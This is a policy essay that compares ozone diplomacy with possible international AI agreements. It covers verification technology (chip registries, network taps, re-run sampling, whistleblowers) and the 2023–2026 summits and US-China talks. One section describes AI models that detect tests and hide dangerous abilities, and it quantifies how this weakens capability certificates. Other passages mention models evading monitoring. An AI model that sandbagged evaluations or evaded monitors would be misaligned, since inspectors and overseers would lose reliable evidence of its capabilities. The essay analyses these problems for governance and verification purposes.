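The timing may be much less favourable for AI than it was for ozone. Ozone loss built up over decades, so governments could start with a 50% cut and strengthen it as the evidence improved. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, think that AI might bring a long period of potentially catastrophic risks, or that even more severe ones might emerge suddenly. Gradual strengthening would suit the slower case, but if the risks emerged suddenly, the first version of an agreement might be the only one that matters. The six years it took to detect the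 CFC-11 violation delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but a secret AI project undetected for as long could finish well before anyone responded. The threshold experiments suggest that uncertainty about the danger point makes coordination harder still.

Cheating on an AI agreement also brings a larger reward. A foam factory that used illegal CFC-11 saved money on materials, whereas a state that secretly continued frontier development might gain a military and economic lead. In Finke's view, AI poses an extinction risk, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and restricting it means forgoing economic benefits, as environmental rules do. Trade penalties that were strong enough for products such as refrigerators might therefore be too weak for AI.

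Frontier AI has no ready substitute either. Narrow systems could do some of the same work in medicine or engineering, and existing general models would remain useful. But a company that wants the most capable system cannot buy a safe equivalent, so a strict limit on frontier AI would be more like the ban on methyl bromide than the ban on CFCs. If safety research gave a developer a safer way to reach the same capabilities, the developer could profit from a rule that required its competitors to use it, much as DuPont profited from selling CFC replacements.

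No government has an estimate for AI like the one that made the American decision on ozone easy. The United States did not need assurance or enforcement before acting on CFCs, but a major power would want one or the other before acting on AI, unless it expected a catastrophe to be extremely harmful.

### A trade ban and a benefit fund for AI

An AI trade ban could forbid members to sell advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing to countries outside the agreement. Any country could escape the ban by accepting the same rules as the members, which is not true of American export controls on chips. Members might also refuse to buy AI services from companies based in non-member countries, so a developer that moved to one would lose its best customers.

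Under the Montreal Protocol, a country's consumption of a chemical equals its production plus imports minus exports. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that all members have binding, measurable commitments with deadlines. Governments could count new chips with the same formula. A country that makes none, imports 500,000 and re-exports 50,000 has added 450,000 to its stock. Because chips keep working for years, inspectors would need a running total, and smuggled chips would not appear in it.

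The ban would work best against countries that depend on members for chips. It would put less pressure on China as its own chip industry grows, and a club without the United States would lack the companies that design most advanced chips. Trained models are even harder to withhold once published. A ban could keep smaller states from hosting runaway projects, but the United States and China would have to join for other reasons.

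A benefit fund could pay for computing time, safety testers and useful applications in countries that agree not to host unrestricted frontier projects. The ozone fund's budget of about $230 million a year would buy very little frontier computing. A larger fund might still be cheap for the leading states if it kept dozens of countries from becoming havens for such projects. Such a fund would not satisfy a close competitor, which would expect a substantial share of the value of advanced AI, as in Tan's proposal to share the prize.

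Access to chips or models could serve as the reward instead of cash, but each creates a different problem of trust. A country that has received chips can leave the agreement and use them to race. Suppose membership costs a country $1 billion a year in lost opportunities and it receives $10 billion worth of chips up front. It has a strong reason to join, but little reason to stay once it has the chips. If it instead receives access to models worth $2 billion a year through a supplier's data centres, it gains a net $1 billion each year it stays, and the supplier can cut it off if it cheats.

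But the recipient would fear that power to cut off access. A government might refuse to build its hospitals and industry around models that a foreign power could withdraw in a dispute, or that let their owner see what the government's officials were asking. Chips on its own territory would protect it better. Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on this kind of protection, since the leader keeps sharing only while the laggard could still return to the race. Delivering chips in yearly batches would be a compromise, because the recipient would keep the chips it had already received and the supplier could still withhold the next batch.

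## Tests of verification technology

Members can withhold chips or models from a cheater only once they know about the cheating. Cheating is hard to detect in AI because forbidden and permitted work can run on the same chips in the same building. Engineers have designed several ways to check what a data centre is running without exposing its models, but they have built only a few of them and tested even fewer.

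### What a rule could measure

A rule needs a quantity that inspectors can measure and that rises and falls with the danger. No candidate does both well.

| Quantity | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10²⁶ operations | Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute |
| Number and location of chips | Members register every advanced chip | A count does not show what the chips are doing |
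| Use of a data centre | A site may run finished models but not train new ones | Both activities use the same hardware |
| Share of AI research done by AI | People must direct a minimum share of the work | Nobody has agreed on a definition, and only the developer has the data |
| Capability | No model above a certain score | A model can score below its real ability |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a new reason to doubt compute limits. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his disclosure that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for domestic regulation.

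A lower threshold makes inspection harder because it covers training runs that need fewer chips. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 3,200 for the same period.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some plans would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If capable models need much less compute than expected, smaller unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous. Another commenter points out that McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

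A rule on how a data centre may be used would be less sensitive to better algorithms, because it could ban training of any size at the site. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, lists compliance with such a rule among the claims that developers might one day be able to prove. But training is not always easy to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, a model produces huge numbers of answers and then learns from their grades. Much of that work looks like ordinary use.

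The share of AI research done by AI bears closely on a common fear that AI systems will improve their successors faster than anyone can supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. This arrangement might suit a national regulator, but governments would be much less willing to let a rival's inspectors see how their best developers do research.

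### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's capability by how well it predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, while one that always gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11 and a perplexity of 1.11.

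Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss falls to about 0.68–0.7 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. He published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

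Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI devised.

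| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a high loss may also be capable. An inspector could therefore use loss to prove some violations but not to prove compliance.

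OpenAI's longer record supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of its progress came from training after pretraining. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It found that, among open-weight models, those with equally good pretraining still improved about 52% as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for closed models under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months. It might take less time, because developers who could no longer gain from pretraining would put more effort into the later stages.

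Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports his view that reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents. A cap on loss could therefore change developers' behaviour and make the resulting AI less safe.

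Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose models A and B predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If A divides the text into 1,300 tokens and B into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only B. Davidmanheim thinks a naive comparison would penalise Anthropic in this way, since its models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A fairly simple solution would be for an independent body to test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters.

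Gaming is harder to prevent. A developer could alter a model or its training so that the official score gets worse while the model's useful abilities stay the same, and Kaplan thinks this would require almost no resources. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training data and algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

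Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They argue that even a temporary slowdown would gain time, and that companies could amend a flawed standard as its weaknesses appeared. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. These discoveries could leak, or a company that left the agreement could use them all at once and quickly reach the point where it would have been without the limit.

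Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have outside auditors check the results from inside the companies. This package is reasonable for a voluntary arrangement between a few American companies, but two of the three additional measures depend on tests of the finished model.

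### When a model suspects a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Inspectors can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, although a model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. A model might also hide an ability when it thinks someone is measuring it.

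A certificate from the same test is much weaker evidence of safety if models can detect the test and hide a dangerous ability. Suppose half of all new models have such an ability, the test normally reveals it 90% of the time, and harmless models always pass. A model that passes has a 9% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models detect the test and hide the ability 60% of the time, the test catches only 36% of them, and a model that passes has a 39% chance of being dangerous.

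Capability tests are less reliable under a treaty because the state under inspection wants its models to pass. In ordinary product testing, a developer usually wants to find out what its model can do, but under a cap on capability it gains from a low score, and it controls the training that shapes how the model responds to tests. Auditors can sometimes bring out hidden abilities by training the model further, but they would need direct access to it.

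Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing as they approach his proposed range, so capability tests would become a less reliable way to tell when the limit starts to matter. A failed test would still be strong evidence of danger. To prove that a state is complying, inspectors need measurements that the model can't influence, such as a site's chip count or electricity use.

### What inspectors would have to establish

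Suppose a country declares that one of its data centres spent March running an approved model and training another below the agreed limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verification problem into four questions:

- Did the site produce its models and their outputs in the way the country claims?
- Do the models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires?
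- Do the declared jobs account for everything the site did in March?
- Does the country have other data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it has not declared?

Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A run of 10²⁵ operations on 3,200 chips is near the bottom of that range, so more efficient training could put dangerous projects below it.

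*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also from 2025, deliberately assumes difficult conditions. It supposes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the assumption about algorithms was realistic.

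Harack and colleagues then assess which kinds of agreement states could verify.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
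| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The forecast for data centres is encouraging, but it depends on an effort that governments had not yet made. They would have to install special equipment in data centres and build a separate centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results without leaking them. Even if serious work had started in 2025, the five years would not end until 2030.

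Weapons remain difficult to verify because they move around and armies are unwilling to let anyone examine them. This agrees with Vaynman and Volpe's view that military AI is among the hardest technologies to control. But Harack and colleagues show that a rule on all large computations in data centres, military or civilian, need not be as difficult to verify.

### The main checks compared

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three use technology: features built into chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Any layer could in principle verify compliance alone if it were complete, but each has weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. The table also lists chip registries, which the technical layers need as a starting point.

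| Check | What it can show | What it may expose | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | How much compute each declared site has | Location, size and layout of sites | Soon, with existing methods |
| Network recording | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Models and data, if the recordings leak | After several years of development |
| Power sensors and re-running samples | Whether declared jobs are genuine and account for the site's activity | Training code and data, if the trusted centre leaks | After several years of development |
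| Features built into chips | Which programs and models a chip ran | Potentially everything the chip processes | Basic versions exist; strong ones may require new chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | With little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Whatever the agencies can find | Already in use |

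### Counting chips

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and every later owner would report where the chip is and when it changes hands. Inspectors would visit data centres, compare the chips with the records and investigate any that are missing. They would learn the maximum compute a site could have used in a given period, without seeing any models.

States could start with the methods they already use to track other valuable equipment. A ban on new frontier data centres would be comparatively easy to check this way, but a limit on training would need other checks as well.

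Chips sold before the registry existed are a larger problem. At the rate in the earlier example, the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents in China could carry out about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Smugglers have no records to hand over, so members would need an initial inventory, and each would have to check whether the other's was complete. Satellites can help find chips in large buildings with unusual power supplies, but not the same number spread across hundreds of ordinary buildings.

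### Recording and re-running the work

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can check what the chips are doing. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and a small recording device, called a network tap, can copy that traffic as it passes. One possible procedure has five steps:

1. Both sides examine the device to make sure that it records only what they agreed and can't transmit anything.
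2. The device stores encrypted copies of the traffic at the site, with a short digital fingerprint of each part that would reveal any later change.
3. The developer declares what job the chips were doing.
4. Inspectors choose some periods at random after the developer has made its declaration.
5. A small computing centre that both sides trust re-runs those parts of the job and reports only whether the results match.

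Because the centre examines a sample, the check can be fairly cheap. If a fraction f of the declared parts are false and the centre re-runs n of them, its chance of finding at least one false part is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the parts of a training run are false, re-running 46 parts gives a 37% chance of detecting at least one false part. This is the detection chance that the two-state pause required when the cost of catastrophe was 1. Re-running 300 parts raises the chance to 95%, and for a training run with 10,000 parts, this takes 3% of the run's compute.

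Turning this calculation into a working system would require solving several engineering problems. Chips may perform the same operations in slightly different orders, so even an honest re-run can give slightly different results. Inspectors have to allow for these differences, and a cheater could try to hide within the tolerance. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might prepare code or data specifically to fool the test, and they list better detection of this as an open research problem.

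Re-running declared work does not reveal undeclared work. To detect that, inspectors would measure a site's power use or other physical signals and estimate how much computing it did. If they estimated 285,000 chip-days in a month and the declared jobs explained only 240,000, the developer would have to account for the other 45,000.

The accounts are less useful at very large sites, just as plutonium accounts are at very large plants. If the accounts have an error of 5%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide about 1.8 million chip-days a year, enough for six training runs of 10²⁵ operations each. To find the hidden work, inspectors would need either much more precise measurements or the network recordings.

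Network taps and power sensors have an important political advantage, because developers could attach them to chips they already own and both governments could help design them. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest kinds of tap would still require new hardware around the chips. The trusted centre would also attract spies, because samples of the most secret training runs would pass through it.

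### Checks inside the chip

A chip can record its own activity. Many modern chips already have a feature called secure boot, which stops them from starting with unapproved software. Another feature, confidential computing, protects data while the chip is processing it and can produce a signed statement of what program is running. A verification system could combine the two. Approved software would log each job, and the chip would sign the log. Inspectors would check the signature, then analyse the log without seeing the model.

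Using chips for verification would in principle give more detailed evidence than any other check, but both sides would have to trust the chip. China would suspect an American design of containing a hidden way to spy on it or shut the chip down, and the United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese design. Inspectors would need to compare the physical circuits with the published design, which nobody can yet do reliably at the required scale. Developers might also have to replace chips that are too insecure to modify.

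Features that can report a violation could often block it too. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of this power, so that no state could use verification to switch off a rival's computers.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

People can report violations that no device would detect, such as a hidden data centre or a false declaration. A whistleblower programme might give staff a secure way to contact inspectors, protect those who use it, and limit what they may reveal. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and look for contradictions. Neither method needs new technology, so states could introduce both long before the network devices were ready.

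A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of 100 people who know has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%, compared with 18% for 20 people. The chance is lower in a state that chooses loyal staff and threatens their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but the scientist who described it to the British did not defect until 17 years after the treaty that banned it.

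AI may weaken this layer further. If AI systems do most of the research on a secret project, fewer people need to know about it, so there are fewer potential witnesses. The share of AI research done by AI therefore matters for verification as well as for danger.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other state's permission, but their findings are hard to use as evidence. A government may not be able to prove an accusation to other countries without revealing its sources, and the accused state can dismiss the evidence as invented. Spying also worsens relations between states, whereas agreed inspections can improve them.

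### Combining imperfect checks

A state that evades one check may still be caught by another. If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 78%. That was enough to sustain the two-state pause even when neither side feared catastrophe. With the harm from catastrophe set at 1, two checks with a 21% chance each would be enough.

These sums are valid only if the checks fail for different reasons. A government that can silence whistleblowers could also coach employees before interviews, and a single flaw in the trusted computing centre would affect both network recordings and re-run samples. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but that is clearer for a power meter and a whistleblower than for two devices that depend on the same analysis.

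More checks also bring more false alarms. If each of six layers wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, at least one will do so about 11% of the time. When false alarms at roughly that rate triggered a race, the two-state pause was harder to sustain. Members should therefore agree in advance to investigate a single alarm before retaliating, although each investigation gives a real cheater more time.

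### The pilots of 2026

Amodo is building a pilot of the re-running method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, which checks a model's outputs against those of a trusted copy while allowing for small numerical differences. The company is also working on fingerprints for network data, analysis of power use and ways to prove that a computer's memory is empty, so that nothing can remain hidden between jobs.

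The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose task is to defeat the verification checks, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This makes the tests more credible, since a company that develops verification equipment has an interest in reporting that it works.

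Amodo's article describes both projects but reports no results from either. The pilots therefore show that engineers have moved from designs to hardware, but not how often the checks catch a violation or raise a false alarm. A government would need to know both rates before relying on the checks.

The tests are also much smaller in scale than verification under a treaty would be. A system that works on one rack might slow down a cluster of 30,000 chips or produce more recordings than anyone could analyse. A determined state could spend far more on evasion than a red team can, and might have years to study the equipment. Failures in these early tests would be useful, because engineers can fix a weakness much more easily before thousands of data centres have installed the device.

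Amodo compares the work with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This let both sides try the same instruments before they had to rely on them. In an AI equivalent, American and Chinese engineers would examine the same network tap and try to defeat it on a cluster that contained no secrets. The exercise would cost little and commit neither government to a limit, but it could shorten the preparation for one by years.

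## AI agreements and talks from 2023 to 2026

The AI agreements governments have reached so far do not provide for inspections. They mostly commit states to discuss risks, pay for research or encourage companies to behave well. They require so little of states that even a small change in behaviour could justify them, but it is hard to find any change from several of them.

### Four summits

Britain announced the first AI summit in June 2023 and hosted it at Bletchley Park that November. The signatories of the summit's declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to keep talking and to develop their own policies.

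| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To identify shared risks and support a scientific report | Any duty on developers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies signed separate commitments | Governments: to work on thresholds for severe risks. Companies: to publish safety frameworks | Penalties; the Chinese government's signature |
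| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Most of the earlier work on catastrophic risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Limits of any kind |

The most practical result of Bletchley was a smaller deal, without China, in which leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet done so. By the end of that year, British and American government testers had jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Governments had not had that kind of access before, though Britain had set up its testing team before the deal.

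Companies made the strongest commitments at the Seoul summit, where they promised to state at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Later summits produced weaker commitments with more signatures. Britain and the United States declined to sign even the mild Paris declaration. Britain thought it was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation. In New Delhi, companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, which is useful but has little to do with racing or loss of control.

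### How well companies kept their promises

The companies' promises are easier to check than the governments' because they name specific actions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These commitments were to one government, but they covered much the same topics as the later international ones. The average score was 53%, and the best, OpenAI's, was 83%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

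The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its models well and told nobody would still get zero. But undisclosed compliance gives a rival government little more reason to trust a promise than noncompliance does.

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, making 20. By the end of 2025, 12 of them had published safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the commitments can account for nine at most. Several of the nine appeared in the days before the deadline, the Paris summit, which suggests that the commitments at least affected the timing.

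The 12 published frameworks scored only 8% to 35% when Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any framework specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although the main promise made in Seoul was to stop when risks became unmanageable.

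Nobody has the authority to rule on an alleged breach of the Seoul commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and the dispute went no further.

A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks like those companies promised at the Seoul summit, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects something similar. Legislators could write such rules more easily because companies had already shown that they could produce the frameworks. This is probably the summit's largest effect, though domestic law was needed to make the frameworks binding.

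### Institutes, a convention and a UN panel

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes have run joint tests and found that small differences in method, such as the wording of a translated prompt, can change a result. Governments would need this groundwork before they could agree to accept one another's tests. But the network can't require anyone to use its methods, and its members' priorities have shifted. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The network later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

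The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation. It commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It exempts national security, and lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to companies or regulate them by other means. The treaty takes legal force only after five signatories have ratified it. It will probably have almost no effect on frontier AI, because European signatories already had strict laws on much of what it covers and the exemptions remove most of what matters for a race between states. Frontier AI was never its main focus, and it could still help people whom a government's algorithm has treated unfairly.

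The United Nations took nearly a year to turn a general promise made in September 2024 into two new bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise evidence without recommending policies and do not cover military AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every government but has no power to make decisions. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

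The UN panel does similar work to the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The report came out as an interim version in 2024 and in full editions in 2025 and 2026. Its editors found a yearly schedule too slow and added two short updates in late 2025. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second. Having two overlapping scientific reviews wastes a modest amount of experts' time. It would do more harm if governments used only the findings that suited them, for example if the United States ignored both reviews and China cited only the UN's.

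### The price of consensus

Critics of these arrangements say that when every party must consent to a decision, the least enthusiastic one determines its content. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

Suppose five governments are considering mandatory safety tests before AI models are released, and the longest tests they would accept last 0, 2, 6, 8 and 12 weeks. If all five must agree, there will be no mandatory tests. Without the most reluctant government, the other four can agree on two weeks. Without the two most reluctant, the remaining three can agree on six weeks, which brings more testing in total (18 country-weeks against 8). But if either of those two is the United States or China, the three-member agreement would not cover a large part of frontier AI development.

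Defenders reply that shared facts and regular contact make later deals easier to reach. In 1979, for example, the members of a European convention on air pollution accepted almost no binding duties, but they agreed to support a common network of monitoring stations, which helped show whose sulphur was falling on whose forests. In 1985 many of them signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Several had already been planning such cuts, so the protocol's effect is disputed, but it would have been hard to negotiate without the measurements.

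If the same were happening with AI, the agreements should get deeper over time. They did between Bletchley and Seoul, but then the summits turned to other subjects. The contacts have lasted better than the content of the agreements, since the institutes' staff still work together. The reply lacks an example of two frontier states using these agreements or contacts to agree on a limit.

### Talks between the United States and China before 2026

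Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no second round. In November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement took a year of intermittent diplomacy and required no visible change from either side. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had not previously made that commitment jointly with the United States, and the statement would make a later reversal more embarrassing, but nobody can inspect a nuclear command system to check compliance. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a human could remain in formal control but have ten minutes to decide based on an AI system's false report of incoming missiles.

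Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish shared guardrails. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology. Without a written agreement, either government could easily deny what was agreed, and officials would have nothing to carry out.

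### The September deal in two versions

More concrete results came in September. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had discussed AI in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

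| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not use it and lists AI as the seventh of eight items.

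The different names matter because officials had not defined an incident. American officials might expect a call about a model that has broken into foreign computers, while Chinese officials might also want one about a deepfake that causes panic. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what form a notification would take. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

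A channel also helps little if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. With AI, the state whose model has escaped must also be willing to call, even though calling means admitting a failure and revealing something about what the model can do. It has the most reason to stay silent when the model is secret and powerful, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

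The visit produced other arrangements that might help. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relations. The article also reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

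### What each side wanted from the dialogue

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump was less keen. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

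Chinese commentary was more specific. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It said that time had been short in September and that the November round would take up concrete questions. The two sides might agree on how to grade risks, and on which incidents a state must report, how quickly and in what detail. It also called for consequences for a state that failed to report, which would make reporting through the channel a real obligation, though a fairly light one.

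China also wanted more countries involved. In September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance and that dialogue with the United States was one useful pathway (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump rejected that approach on 19 November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

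China probably prefers the UN because it can expect support there from developing countries that want access to AI, while the United States would be one vote among many. The United States probably prefers a two-party dialogue because it would negotiate as the leader. The two countries could set up a channel for communicating about incidents without agreeing on a forum, but they would need to agree on one to set common standards.

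### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met the same day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The report did not specify the guardrails.

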